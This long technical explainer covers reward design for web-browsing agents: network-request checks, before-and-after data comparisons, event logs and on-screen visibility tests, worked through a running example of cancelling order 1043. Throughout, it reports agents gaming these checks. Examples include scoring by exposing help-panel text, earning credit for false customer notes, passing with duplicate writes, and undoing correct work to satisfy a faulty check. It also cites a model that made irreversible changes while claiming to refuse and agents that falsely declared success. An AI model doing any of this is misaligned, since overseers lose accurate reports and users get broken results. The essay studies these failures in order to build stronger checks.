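In the earlier group of four attempts, the cancellation had an advantage of −0.24 under the reward for increases in similarity. With the request check, it is the only attempt that scores, so its advantage is +1.73 and training reinforces it.

The drawback is that the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts in which none cancels the order. A designer might give partial credit for opening the cancellation form. The agent can earn that credit with a view-only action, so the designer should give it only once per run and keep it well below the reward for cancelling.

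The table of expected values leaves out the referer on purpose. If the designer required the request to come from the order's own page, an agent that successfully cancelled the order from the list of orders would fail.

### Requests that do not achieve anything

A request shows what the agent asked for, but the server may refuse it. *Securing Web Agents* gives two examples from an agent called Baya, which writes a program to do the task instead of clicking through the site. When the program adds an item to a wish list without specifying the quantity, the shop returns status 500. When it searches with an unsupported filter, the shop returns status 400 and a message that names the invalid field. A check that requires a success code would reject both requests.

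A success code is weaker evidence that the server accepted the request. Many sites return 200 with a page that displays an error, such as "This order has already shipped". Others redirect the browser whether they accept or refuse a form and show any error on the next page, so a 302 status does not distinguish the two outcomes. GraphQL services commonly return 200 and list any errors in the body.

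One answer is to read the response body, which the HAR format can store. ServiceNow's documented settings for its network evaluator cover the response's status but not its body, so a designer would have to add this check. Suppose the shop refuses to cancel order 1043 and returns the order page with an error at the top. The page's source still contains the collapsed help panel, with the words "has", "been" and "cancelled", so a search for those words in the body would pass the failed request. This is the same reason that textContent gave the starting page a score of 1.0. Reading a specific field is safer, for example a status field with the value "cancelled" in a JSON response.

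*ClawBench* cannot use the website's response, because it blocks the final request before the website receives it. A model judge compares the payload with one from a human run and accepts values that mean the same thing. A pass shows that the agent tried to submit the right data, but not that the website would have accepted it, since a time slot might have gone or the shop might have rejected the address. This limitation is reasonable for an evaluation on live websites, where letting requests through would place real orders. In a training environment with its own copy of the shop, the designer can let the request through and check the response.

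### Later requests can undo earlier ones

Suppose the agent cancels order 1043, sees a warning about refunds and clicks "Restore order". The trace contains the expected cancellation, but the order is active again.

The last-event rule helps if both requests go to the same address. If a task is to set a price to 10, and the agent saves 10 and then 12, the evaluator checks the second request and fails the run. But a shop might use a separate address, such as /orders/restore, for restoring an order. If the evaluator checks only events with the expected address, as in ServiceNow's reference page, it ignores the restore request and passes the run.

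The same rule can make the verdict depend on the sequence of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent correctly cancels order 1043 but also cancels order 1044 by mistake, and both requests go to /orders/cancel. If it cancels 1043 first, the last request has the wrong order number and the run fails. If it cancels 1044 first, the last request is correct and the run passes, although the damage is the same.

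A designer could add a list of forbidden requests, such as restoring order 1043 or cancelling any other order. ServiceNow's documented settings have no option for this, since they only describe requests that should appear. Such a list would also cover only the mistakes the designer had thought of. Comparing the application's data before and after the run can reveal other unwanted changes.

### Different requests can have the same result

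An agent can also complete the task without sending the expected request. Baya calls functions the website provides for programs, which may use a different address, method or payload from the form in the browser. For example, WebArena Verified may recognise a new forum post by a form submission and its 302 response. Baya can create the post without that submission, so the network check would wrongly mark the task as failed. The researchers therefore scored Baya on the information it returned and the resulting state of the website, instead of using the network evaluator.

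Their example of reordering an item shows how much the traces can differ. In the browser, an agent opens the order history and clicks "Reorder". Through the programming interface, it has to look up the customer, find the item, create a cart, add the item, supply the delivery and payment details, and submit the order.

This problem is smaller for an interface agent that can only click, type and scroll, because the website's own code creates the agent's requests. But a site may have two buttons that do the same thing through different addresses, and a software update may change the address a button uses without changing its appearance. Network checks don't depend on fragile page layouts, but they do depend on server details, which can also change.

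In training, an agent that meets this kind of false negative would tend to learn the route the check accepts. That does little harm if the accepted route is an ordinary one. It does more harm if the check rejects the only route the agent can find at first, because every attempt then scores 0.

### Tasks without a decisive request

Some tasks involve no write request to check. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has one check of the agent's structured answer but may have no network check, particularly if the agent only has to retrieve information. In one task, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023, and the evaluator compares the five numbers with the correct ones. A network check could confirm that the agent opened the order report, but not that it read the report correctly. If opening the report earned credit, an agent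 could also get that credit without answering the question.

The argument that an agent cannot earn the reward just by viewing a page applies only to tasks that change data on the server. Some tasks only ask the agent to open a page. For the GitLab task "Open my todos page", for example, the expected evidence is a GET request for that page.

ServiceNow also lists things that a network trace cannot verify, including the page's appearance, whether particular text is on it, and client-side state (data held only in the browser). A trace may show that the server sent some text to the browser, but not that the page displayed it where a user could see it. The browser may send no request when it sorts a table itself, or when the agent fills in a form without submitting it. *Securing Web Agents* excluded tasks such as drafting a message without sending it, because its evaluation could not score them.

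### Reading the record afterwards

One further check addresses several of these weaknesses. Once the agent has stopped, the checker can send its own request for order 1043 and read the order's status in the response. If the shop refused the cancellation, or the agent later restored the order, the status will not be "cancelled". If the agent cancelled the order by an unusual route, the status will be "cancelled" even though the expected request is missing. This check also catches cases where the server accepts a correct request but saves the wrong value, which a check of the agent's request and its status code would miss.

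The trace is still useful alongside the record. If someone had cancelled order 1043 before the run began, the final status would be correct even if the agent did nothing, but the trace would show that it had sent no cancellation. The trace would also show if the agent had cancelled order 1044 by mistake, which would not appear in the record for order 1043.

Reading the record requires a running copy of the shop at the end of each run, which is less convenient than scoring from files alone. The checker can save the response to its own request with the trace, so that a designer who later finds a mistake in the check can rescore the run from the saved files after the shop has shut down.

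## The case for checking the application's stored data

The main argument for checking stored data is that it directly tests the result the user wants. Someone who asks an agent to cancel order 1043 wants the shop's record of that order to change. The network request leads to that change, and the confirmation message is only a sign of it. Checking the record also works whatever route the agent took, so the designer doesn't need a list of accepted requests.

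Reading only one order's status after the run misses changes to the rest of the shop's data. An agent told to cancel order 1043 could cancel every order on the page and still earn full reward. A stricter check compares all the data before and after the run.

### Comparing the data before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this kind of comparison to score 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their agents write code that calls the services, but the check would work the same way for an agent that clicks:

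1. Reset the application to a fixed starting state and copy its tables.
2. Let the agent run.
3. Copy the tables again.
4. Match rows by their identifiers and list every added, deleted or modified row.
5. Compare this list with the changes the task requires.

Each required change, called an assertion, specifies a table, a type of change, conditions on the fields and the expected number of rows. The designer also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update, which changes whenever anything else does. An assertion must then account for every remaining change. Pysklo and colleagues call this the closed-world rule, and any change it does not cover is a side effect. For a single task, the score is:

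score = clean × (assertions satisfied / total assertions)

Here "clean" is 1 if the run had no side effects and 0 otherwise, so any side effect cancels all partial credit.

Suppose the shop has a table of orders and a table of refunds, and cancelling an order adds a refund. The task has two assertions: the status of order 1043 changes from "processing" to "cancelled", and one refund appears for order 1043. The designer sets the check to ignore the times when someone last viewed or updated an order.

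| Run | Changes in the data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the help panel | None | 0 |
| Cancels 1043 | 1043 cancelled, one refund added | 1 |
| Cancels 1043, then restores it | None, if restoring removes the refund | 0 |
| Cancels 1044 by mistake | 1044 cancelled, one refund added | 0 |
| Cancels 1043 and 1044 | Both cancelled, two refunds added | 0 |

The last run satisfies both assertions and fails only because of the closed-world rule. It fails no matter which order the agent cancels first, but the last-event rule for network requests could pass it.

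The rule also changes what the agent learns. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, one cancels only order 1043, one cancels both orders and two do nothing. If the reward checks only the status of order 1043, the first two attempts each score 1 and get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the unwanted cancellation as strongly as the correct run. With the full comparison, the correct run gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58.

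### Checks that miss unwanted changes

Existing checks are better at confirming the requested change than at ruling out others. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Richard Abrich edited correct runs by hand and tested whether two benchmarks' checkers detected the changes. Every confirmed false positive came from a run that did the task and also changed something else, and none came from the omissions or wrong values he planted. He designed the edits after reading the checkers' code, so this contrast partly reflects where he looked.

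One task in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, is to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and the run still passed. The tests matched each new request to an expected one by its recipient but did not count the requests. In six of 48 tasks, a repeated write changed the data and the run still passed. A check on the number of new rows rejected all six runs and accepted the matching correct ones.

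In 29 of the 249 published baseline runs that created a payment request, the agent made the same call twice. All 29 failed AppWorld's tests. Under the three training methods that Abrich examined, a run with a duplicate call that still passes earns the same reward as a correct run, so training would neither encourage nor correct the duplication. Abrich did not train an agent himself, but he cites another study in which making half the training checkers too permissive cut measured capability by 7 points.

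The WorkArena result shows that a checker can lose evidence it stores in the web page. WorkArena's tasks include filling in forms in ServiceNow's software. A script in the page sets a flag if a field outside the task changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the checker once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which he had filled in an extra field, although the saved records contained the extra values. The checker could catch these changes if it kept the flag outside the page or compared the record's other fields with their defaults. Abrich tested only the first fix, which rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. He heads a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, so he has an interest in such findings, but he has published the code and evidence.

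*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found a similar pattern in damage caused by agents. In its main task, three models damaged data 20 times. In 18 of these cases, they left the status field unchanged but edited other fields, such as the description or closing notes. The environment's checker scored all 18 as successes, while a comparison of the whole state classed them as damage. On another task, a Llama model made an irreversible change in 12 of 16 runs while claiming to have refused. A judge that read only the transcript would have scored those runs as safe refusals. The paper found this mismatch in only one family of models.

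### Weighted checkpoints in SaaS-Bench

Designers of long tasks must decide how to score an agent that makes only some of the required changes. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 tasks on 23 open-source business applications, in areas such as accounting, healthcare administration and project management. Most tasks involve at least two applications and take more than 100 steps. The agents work only through a browser and cannot run their own JavaScript or reach the databases, APIs or checking code.

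Each task has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint has a weight. The benchmark uses three kinds of check:

| Kind | What it examines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State-Check | Stored data and files | A database record, an API response, a number within a tolerance, a sent email |
| Content-Check | Text in documents | A matching phrase, a field extracted from a document |
| LLM-Judge | Open-ended output | The quality of a report, the contents of a chart |

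Only the first kind checks stored data in the sense used here. A Content-Check that looks for words but ignores their context can have the same weakness as the similarity reward for order 1043.

In one accounting task, a database query caught an error that the agent had missed on the screen. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to create a company as a customer, but its form entries created a person instead. A later report showed the person's name with the company's name in brackets and the expected balance of $55,000, which the agent took as confirmation. A query for the company as a customer found nothing. The invoice, payment and balance checks also looked for that customer, so they failed too. The agent therefore lost 10 of the 33 points over a checkpoint worth 1 point. The verdict on the accounts is defensible, but the score counts one mistake several times.

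The benchmark reports two scores. The checkpoint score is the weighted share of checkpoints passed, and the resolved score is 1 only if the agent passes all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average checkpoint score, 43.9%, but resolved only 3.8% of the tasks. In one run, an agent scored 0.80 on an expenses task but dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the error, tried to fix it without checking the result, and then reported the correct date. Shi and colleagues warn that checkpoint scores can overstate how well agents complete tasks. Some of the gap between the two scores arises because small failure rates compound across checkpoints. An agent that passes each of 12 independent checkpoints with a probability of 0.95 completes the task only 54% of the time.

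SaaS-Bench uses these scores for evaluation, but a trainer could also use them as rewards. The best models resolved about four of the 106 tasks, so under an all-or-nothing reward, most groups of attempts would contain no success and the agent would learn nothing from them. Partial credit would distinguish better attempts from worse ones, but it would also reward each checkpoint separately, which would give the agent an incentive to collect the easiest ones.

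Suppose the reward for order 1043 gives 3 points for cancelling the order and 1 point for a note telling the customer it was cancelled, with a model judging the note's clarity. An agent that writes a clear note without cancelling the order earns 1 of the 4 points, a score of 0.25. If the other three attempts in its group score zero, this attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces sending customers a false message. The designer can prevent this by counting the note only if the order's status is "cancelled". The closed-world rule would help less, because the note is a change the task requires.

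### Testing the checks themselves in AgentProofBench

Writing a separate check for every starting state would be slow, so designers want checks they can reuse when the data change. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such checks. Its 97 tasks use the four services that Pysklo and colleagues copied. A model writes a program that receives the task, the state before the run and the state after it, and returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown". The researchers save end states in advance and label them with their own reference rules, so they can test many programs on the same evidence without running an agent again.

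A checking program can fail when it is reused with different starting data. In one task, the agent has to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status, which was "Active" in the data the program's author saw. The researchers then changed the starting status to "Dormant" without changing the instruction or program. One program had stored the word "Active", so it rejected correct runs and accepted a run that wrongly changed the status back. Another program for the same task compared the status before and after the run and judged every case correctly.

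The main panel has 556 end states from ordinary agent runs, 452 successes and 104 failures. A checker that passed everything would be right 81% of the time on this panel, so the researchers use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected) / 2

The score is calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. A checker that passes everything scores only 50%. Programs written by DeepSeek Flash scored 92.1%. When the same model instead queried the saved states itself for each verdict, it scored 99.0%. The programs were faster, taking a median of 0.58 seconds per check, compared with 20.69 seconds when the model queried the states itself.

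A separate comparison is more relevant to reward hacking. It covered 36 tasks, with 36 successful states and 99 failed ones that the researchers made by planting specific errors in successful results. The programs accepted 3.5% of the failures, while the model accepted 31.7%. The programs also accepted fewer of the successes, 77.8% compared with the model's 98.6%. If false positives do more damage in training than false negatives, the programs may be the better reward despite their lower balanced accuracy on ordinary runs. This is an inference, because Ning and colleagues did not train an agent against either checker.

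When the programs rejected correct work, the reason was usually trivial. Of 149 wrong rejections examined, 109 came from how a program handled identifiers or value formats. Another nine came from programs that required the agent to leave something unchanged when the task had not asked for this.

The reference labels raise the same question. Ning and colleagues kept a second set of labels, the "explicit-preservation view", for states with planted errors, which were separate from the main panel of 556. It changed 19 labels in seven Linear tasks, and the number of tasks with at least one failed state fell from 61 to 54. This suggests that the 19 states had counted as failures only because they altered data that the instruction had not explicitly protected. Applying the closed-world rule therefore requires deciding what the user would mind, and reasonable designers may disagree. When GPT-6 Astra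 reviewed a sample of the labels, it agreed with 191 of the 192 it could decide. The exception was a run that had left an extra, unused label in the project tracker.

A wrong check can also lead an agent to undo correct work. In one case, an agent had assigned issues to the right team, but the checking program rejected the result because it was checking for a different team, based on an earlier starting state. The agent was told only that its work had failed the check. It then moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the result. The agent did this without any training on this reward, and such training would probably strengthen the effect.

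### Matching events during the run

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, argue for checking a log of events instead of the final state, because the final state doesn't show what steps the agent took to reach it. Their six imitation websites log an event whenever the user does something meaningful, such as choosing a city or adding an item to the basket. Each event has a name and parameters, such as an item's identifier and quantity. The log also includes clicks and scrolls, but the tasks' conditions never refer to them, so the agent gets no credit for scrolling alone.

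Each of the 152 tasks lists the events it requires. Buying a train ticket has seven conditions:

- both cities;
- the date;
- the train;
- the tariff;
- the basket;
- a successful payment.

The task scores 1 if the log satisfies every condition and 0 otherwise, so choosing the wrong tariff gives 0 even if the other six conditions hold. The events can occur in any order, and usually any matching event is enough. But for quantities, the check uses the last value, so the run fails if the task asks for two units and the agent adds a third.

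The events show that an agent's own claim of success can be unreliable. One combination of model and control software declared every task finished but met the conditions on only 59% of them.

The two designs miss different errors when applied to order 1043. The table assumes that the event check requires one event, "order cancelled" with the number 1043, and that the stored data do not record earlier changes.

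| Run | Before-and-after comparison | Event matching |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels 1043, then restores it | Fails | Passes |
| Cancels 1043 and 1044 | Fails | Passes |
| Page logs a cancellation that the server never saves | Fails | Passes |
| Cancels 1044, restores it, then cancels 1043 | Passes | Passes, but the log shows the mistake |
| 1043 was already cancelled, and the agent does nothing | Fails, because nothing changed | Fails |

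In the fourth run, the customer who placed order 1044 may have received a cancellation email. A before-and-after comparison can detect this only if the shop stores sent emails or a history of changes. A designer could use the event log to forbid cancelling any order except 1043, although WebPageBench's conditions only list events that must occur.

Event matching has a clearer advantage when the steps are part of the task. If a user asks to see hotels in Zurich for two guests on certain dates, the agent may change nothing in the hotel's database. WebPageBench can still check the city, dates and number of guests the agent chose. But it cannot check the order of events, so it cannot fully verify tasks that require steps in a particular order.

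*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a process error that checking only the end state would miss. An agent cancelled a reservation and got full marks on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the final database and the agent's last message were both correct. AgentPex, another evaluation tool, scored the run 85 out of 100, partly because the agent had not looked up the reservation again to confirm the cancellation. The customer lost nothing, but skipping this check is risky, as the case of the SaaS-Bench agent with the wrongly dated bill showed.

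WebPageBench requires control of the website, because its designers had to build the events into every page. It also keeps the basket and login data in the browser, so it does not test what happens when the interface doesn't match the server's data. Emelyanov and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent could trigger the right events with the right values without doing the task, but they have not tested this against an agent that was trying to.

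### What it costs to check the data

Someone has to specify the right end state for each task and allow for legitimate alternatives. In SaaS-Bench, only 45% of candidate tasks passed expert review, and many needed two or three rounds. The reviewers also rejected tasks for other reasons, such as unrealistic workflows, so the figure overstates how hard the checks alone are to write.

Reusing a program lowers the cost per check. For the two DeepSeek models in AgentProofBench, writing a program cost a median of 2 cents and 8 cents, and became cheaper than asking the model for each verdict after 12 and 10 checks, respectively. A trainer that samples 16 attempts per task would exceed both break-even points on a single task. These costs exclude the reference rules and human work needed to assess whether a program is good.

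### Live websites

A trainer usually cannot read a live website's database. The benchmarks described here avoid the problem by hosting open-source applications or building copies. Pysklo and colleagues argue that a copy need only respond like the original to the requests that the tasks use. Such a copy is easier to build for services with public documentation than for an ordinary shop.

A checker can read the application's stored data without direct access to the database. AgentProofBench's programs read it through the same programming interface, and with the same permissions, as the agent. A checker for order 1043 could sign in as the customer and read the list of orders before and after the run. It would miss anything the customer cannot see, and on a live site it might attribute other people's changes to the agent. Training also needs many attempts from the same starting point, but a live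 shop can cancel order 1043 only once.

### Tasks that should change nothing

If the task is to report when order 1043 will arrive, the stored data should be the same before and after the agent runs, as it would be if the agent did nothing. Abrich cites an earlier audit which found that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, scored empty responses as successes on some tasks. A designer therefore needs to check the agent's answer separately, and can keep the before-and-after comparison to catch unwanted changes. Tasks that affect only the display may also leave no change in the stored data, and may produce no network request to check.

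### Keeping the evaluator separate

A check on stored data can be trusted only to the extent that the agent is separated from the system that scores it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used BenchJack, an automated auditing tool, on ten agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. This result supports keeping the evaluator and its evidence out of the agent's reach. SaaS-Bench does this by limiting its agents to the browser and resetting the applications before each run.

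Keeping the checker separate does not make a lenient check stricter. In AppWorld, the agent made the duplicate payment request through the app's normal functions and did not interfere with the checker, so only a rule about the number of requests could catch it.

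## The case for counting only what is visible

Some results exist only on the screen, such as a list of orders sorted in the browser. Others are recorded in application data that the designer cannot access. In both cases, the reward has to be based on the page, but the designer can at least exclude text that a user could not have seen.

For order 1043, this rule stops the collapsed help panel from counting, so the starting page scores 0.4 instead of 1.0.

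The visibility rule also applies to clicks. Some process rewards, such as the rule-based baseline in *PRO-CUA*, give credit when a click lands inside the target's box. If a cookie banner covers that part of the target, the click goes to the banner, but a check that compares only coordinates would still reward the agent.

### The test, step by step

A program can test a piece of text or a control in five steps and reject it at the first one that fails:

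1. Check that the element is in the document and that the browser renders it. An element with the style "display: none" fails, as does everything inside it. An element whose computed visibility is "hidden" also fails.
2. Measure the element's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. The width and height must both be above zero.
3. Multiply the element's opacity by the opacity of every ancestor. The result must be above a limit that the designer chooses, such as 0.5.
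4. Cut the box down to the part inside the visible area of the page and inside every ancestor that clips its contents, such as a scrolling list. Some of the box must remain.
5. Pick several points in the remaining part and look up which element is on top at each. A point counts as uncovered if the top element is the target itself or something inside it, such as a button's label.

The third step includes ancestors because an element's own style does not reflect them. Text with an opacity of 1 is almost invisible inside a panel with an opacity of 0.05, but a program that reads only the text's own style gets an opacity of 1.

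Browsers can do the fourth step themselves. W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023), a draft standard for detecting when elements come into view, defines the result as a ratio:

intersection ratio = area of the clipped box / area of the full box

If a scrolling list shows only the top 25 pixels of a 100-pixel-high confirmation, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio doesn't change if other elements cover the confirmation, and the draft lists "pixel-accurate information about what was actually displayed" as a non-goal.

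Programmers call the fifth step a hit test. It uses the browser function elementFromPoint, which returns the topmost element at a given position in the visible area, according to MDN's *Document*. The function returns null, meaning no element, for a position outside that area.

### A button partly under a banner

Suppose the shop's "Cancel order" button runs from x = 400 to x = 600 and from y = 500 to y = 540, in pixels from the top left of the visible area. A cookie banner runs from x = 540 to x = 940 and from y = 520 to y = 720. The two overlap in a rectangle 60 pixels wide and 20 high:

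button area = 200 × 40 = 8,000

covered area = 60 × 20 = 1,200

uncovered share = (8,000 − 1,200) / 8,000 = 85%

A program that does not know which elements lie on top can estimate the visible share with hit tests. With eight points, at x = 425, 475, 525 and 575 and at y = 510 and 530, only the test at (575, 530) returns the banner, so the estimate is 7/8, or 87.5%. With 40 evenly spaced points, ten across and four down, six tests return the banner, so the estimate is 85%.

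The uncovered share of a button does not reliably predict whether a click will reach it. If the agent clicks at (580, 528), it hits the banner, even though 85% of the button is in view. A 20-by-20-pixel chat icon in the middle of the button would leave 95% uncovered but intercept a click at the centre. To score a click, the program should test the exact point where the click will land, and do so just before the click, because clicking the banner may close it.

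A high visible share can mislead for text too. In the sentence "Order 1043 has not been cancelled", the word "not" is 3 of the 33 characters. An icon over that word would leave about 91% of the line uncovered and reverse its meaning. The program should therefore check that each word that matters is visible.

The program also needs the right coordinates. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots and came second in a contest on live websites. The service that ran the model shrank each screenshot from 1920 × 1080 pixels to about 1440 × 810 before passing it to the model. The agent's software treated the model's coordinates as full-size ones, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended coordinates. With the same shrinking, a click meant for (580, 528) would land at (435, 396), well above the cancellation button. A checker should test where the click landed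 on the page, which may differ from the point the model returned.

### What testing tools and browsers already check

Software testers use similar checks to make automated tests behave more like users. *Auto-waiting* lists what the browser automation tool Playwright requires before a click. The element must be visible and enabled, its box must stay the same for two animation frames, and a hit test at the click point must find it. If these conditions do not hold within a time limit, the click fails with an error.

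Playwright's definition of "visible" is looser than the five steps above. It requires only that an element have a non-empty box and a computed visibility other than "hidden", so an element that has an opacity of 0 or is off screen can still count as visible. A designer who used this definition for order 1043 could count a fully transparent sentence, or one far down the page.

The conditions also depend on the action. Playwright runs no hit test before filling in a text box, and a "force" option skips the hit test for clicks. Han's tool for filling in text boxes also works when an overlay covers the box. If a click inside an embedded frame appears to do nothing, Han's software sends mouse events to the page by script. These features make agents more reliable, but they can also let an agent operate a control that a user with a mouse could not reach. A designer who wants to count only actions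 open to a user has to check how the software performs each action.

A newer browser feature, Intersection Observer version 2, is stricter. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* explains that it helps to prevent clickjacking, in which a website tricks people into clicking something they cannot see. For example, a dishonest publisher places a transparent advert over a cat video, and people who try to play the video click the advert. Version 2 reports an element as not visible if any of these conditions holds:

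- the element or one of its containers has an opacity below 1;
- the element or one of its containers has a visual filter;
- the page rotates, skews or shrinks the element;
- the browser cannot guarantee that nothing covers it.

Even an element with an opacity of 0.99 fails the check. The browser may report a visible element as not visible, but it must never do the reverse. This bias suits a training reward, because wrongly rewarded runs usually do more damage than wrongly rejected ones. But it can still block learning. If the shop displays every confirmation at an opacity of 0.98, the agent never gets credit for the text, even when it cancels the order. A designer can find such problems by first running the check on a real cancellation.

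Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome since April 2019 and in Edge since January 2020, but none in Firefox or Safari. This is only a small obstacle in training, where the designer chooses the browser. MDN's *IntersectionObserver* notes that calculating visibility takes a lot of computation, so the browser reports it at most once every 100 milliseconds. A checker has to wait for the report before it scores the page.

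In web.dev's sample code, a click on an advert counts only if the advert has been fully visible for at least 800 milliseconds. A reward could use a similar minimum so that text that flashes past doesn't count. If the minimum is too long, a confirmation that disappears after a few seconds won't count either.

### Covers that the tests misjudge

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how interface disturbances, such as pop-ups that cover a control, affect agents. The benchmark adds 42 kinds of disturbance to web and phone tasks. All seven agents tested completed fewer tasks with the disturbances, with relative drops of between 13.8% and 78.6%. Changes to what the agent sees caused a smaller average drop (16.0%) than delays and interruptions (35.3%).

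With these visual changes, the agents that click by coordinates lost relatively little, while several that select page elements lost more, possibly because an agent choosing a button from a list of elements may not notice that something covers it. Wu and colleagues do not claim a cause, because the agents differ in many other ways.

Covering an element can hide its text, intercept clicks meant for it, or both. A hit test detects only whether clicks are intercepted. According to MDN, elementFromPoint skips any element with the style "pointer-events: none", which lets clicks pass through. An opaque decoration with this style could hide a confirmation, yet the hit test would still return the text underneath.

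A transparent layer has the opposite effect. The user can read the text below it, but the layer receives the clicks. A shared browser test on Searchfox, a site for reading browser source code, covers part of this case. The test moves one element over another, and the browser must report the lower one as not visible. When the test then sets the upper element's opacity to 0, the browser must report the lower one as visible again.

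| Element on top | User can read the text below | Click reaches the element below | Hit test returns the element below | Version 2 should report the text as visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, takes clicks | No | No | No | No |
| Opaque, lets clicks through | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transparent, takes clicks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Transparent, lets clicks through | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

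In every row, the hit test matches where the click goes, and version 2 matches what the user can read. A designer should therefore score clicks with the hit test and, where the browser supports it, score text with version 2.

Some errors remain. White text on a white background passes all five steps and satisfies the rules of version 2, because none of them concerns colour. For a point inside an embedded page, elementFromPoint returns the frame that holds the page, so the program has to repeat the test inside the frame.

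The DOM can also contain different characters from the ones on the screen. Han found websites that store rarely used characters and apply a custom font that draws them as digits. A person might see "1043" where a program reading the DOM gets four unrelated symbols. Han's text-reading tool replaces each such symbol with a question mark and reports how many it replaced. Discarding every passage that contains them would lose too much. On one site, these symbols made up only 3.5% of a line but included the value the agent needed.

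On such a site, a check of the DOM's text would reject a correct result. It could also accept a wrong one if the DOM contained "cancelled" but the font displayed another word. An agent that can only click, type and scroll usually cannot change a site's fonts, so these errors are more likely to cause occasional wrong scores than to give the agent something to exploit.

### Comparing the DOM with the pixels

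A program can catch many of these errors by also reading the text from a screenshot. It finds the matching text in the DOM, crops the same area from the screenshot and reads the characters with optical character recognition (OCR). If the two versions differ, it withholds credit or uses only the screenshot version. White text on a white background, text under an opaque decoration and digits drawn by a custom font would all produce a mismatch.

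Han reverses the comparison. The model must first read a value from the screenshot and may use the DOM's text only to verify it.

OCR makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. "Order 1043 has been cancelled" has 25 characters without the spaces, so the chance of reading them all correctly is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A reward that requires an exact match would reject about 22% of genuine confirmations. The designer could allow one or two errors in the ordinary words and require an exact match only for the order number, which OCR would read correctly about 96% of the time. A model that judges screenshots could also compare the two versions, but it would make other kinds of errors.

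### Tying a request to what was on the screen

In *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests*, Shuang, Wong and Lie (2020) combine a check of the screen with a check of the request to protect people whose computers contain malware. The malware might change the amount in a bank transfer, or change the page so that the person agrees to something else. In both cases, the bank's server receives a valid request and cannot detect that the person did not intend it.

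The first version of their system was called VInt. Shuang, Zhao and Lie (2023), in *vWitness*, describe a later version, which runs outside the operating system, where the malware cannot interfere with it. It works as follows:

1. The server supplies a description of how the page should look.
2. While the person uses the page, vWitness takes screenshots at random moments and compares them with the description.
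3. It reads what the person enters from the screenshots, using cues such as the text cursor to find the active field.
4. When the person submits the form, it compares the request with those entries.
5. If the display and the request both pass, it adds a digital signature, which the server checks.

A single screenshot at the end would not be enough. As Shuang and colleagues explain, malware could show a false page while the person types and swap in the correct one just before the screenshot. Screenshots at regular intervals have the same weakness, so the later version of vWitness waits a random time of up to 500 milliseconds between screenshots and takes about four a second.

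Rewards for interface agents have a similar timing problem. An agent could leave the help panel open for a final screenshot, while a genuine confirmation might disappear before the screenshot is taken. Recording the screen after every action would capture both for the checker.

The 2020 version was 98.2% accurate on 119 web pages. Shuang and colleagues report 99.97% accuracy for the 2023 version, with an average delay of 197 milliseconds for a whole session. These figures depend partly on websites cooperating. The 2020 version, for instance, required plain backgrounds behind text and could not handle foreign languages. The screen may also not show the value a form will send. A drop-down menu can display "ABC" but submit "xyz", so the system would need a list that matches displayed values to submitted ones.

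This approach would catch a faulty page that displays order 1043 but sends a request to cancel order 1034. A check of the request alone would also reject that run, but it would not show that the page caused the error.

vWitness is less useful against the agent itself. Shuang and colleagues assume an honest user, and they say that the system offers no protection if the user is malicious. In training, the agent takes the user's place, and its behaviour is what the reward has to check. When the agent opens the help panel, the page looks exactly as the shop intended, so vWitness would find nothing wrong.

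Support for visibility tests comes from this kind of security work and from software testing. *RealGUINoise* and *WebFovea* add evidence about the problems agents meet on real pages, but they study existing models without training new ones. None of this work adds a visibility test to a training reward and measures whether agents exploit the reward less.

### Once the agent opens the panel

A visibility test stops the collapsed help panel from scoring, but the agent can still open it. After one click, the help sentence has a normal size and full opacity, and nothing covers it. The sentence then passes all five steps, version 2 and the comparison with the screenshot, because a user could read it. The agent still gets 1.0 without cancelling the order, and on a long page it can still raise the score by scrolling to the sentence.

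Adding the test can make training worse. Without it, every attempt scores 1.0 under the reward that reads textContent, so the agent learns nothing. Now suppose the test is in place, and one of four attempts opens the panel while the other three do nothing. The scores are 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so opening the panel gets an advantage of +1.73 and training reinforces the trick.

One fix is to credit text only if it appears after a state-changing action. The program records the visible lines before each action and, if the action changes the stored state, scores the new lines. Opening the panel changes no stored data, so it earns 0. Cancelling the order replaces "Order 1043, processing" with "Order 1043 has been cancelled", which earns 1.0. The program has to compare whole lines rather than words, because "order" and "1043" were already on the page and would not count as new.

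The designer then has to decide how soon after the change the text must appear. The table compares a strict version, which counts only lines that appear as a direct result of the state-changing action, with a loose one, which counts any new line from then on.

| Run | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the help panel | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels 1043, and the confirmation appears at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
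| Cancels 1043, then has to reload the page to see the confirmation | 0 | 1.0 |
| Saves a new delivery address, then opens the help panel | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cancels 1044 by mistake | 0.8 | 0.8 |

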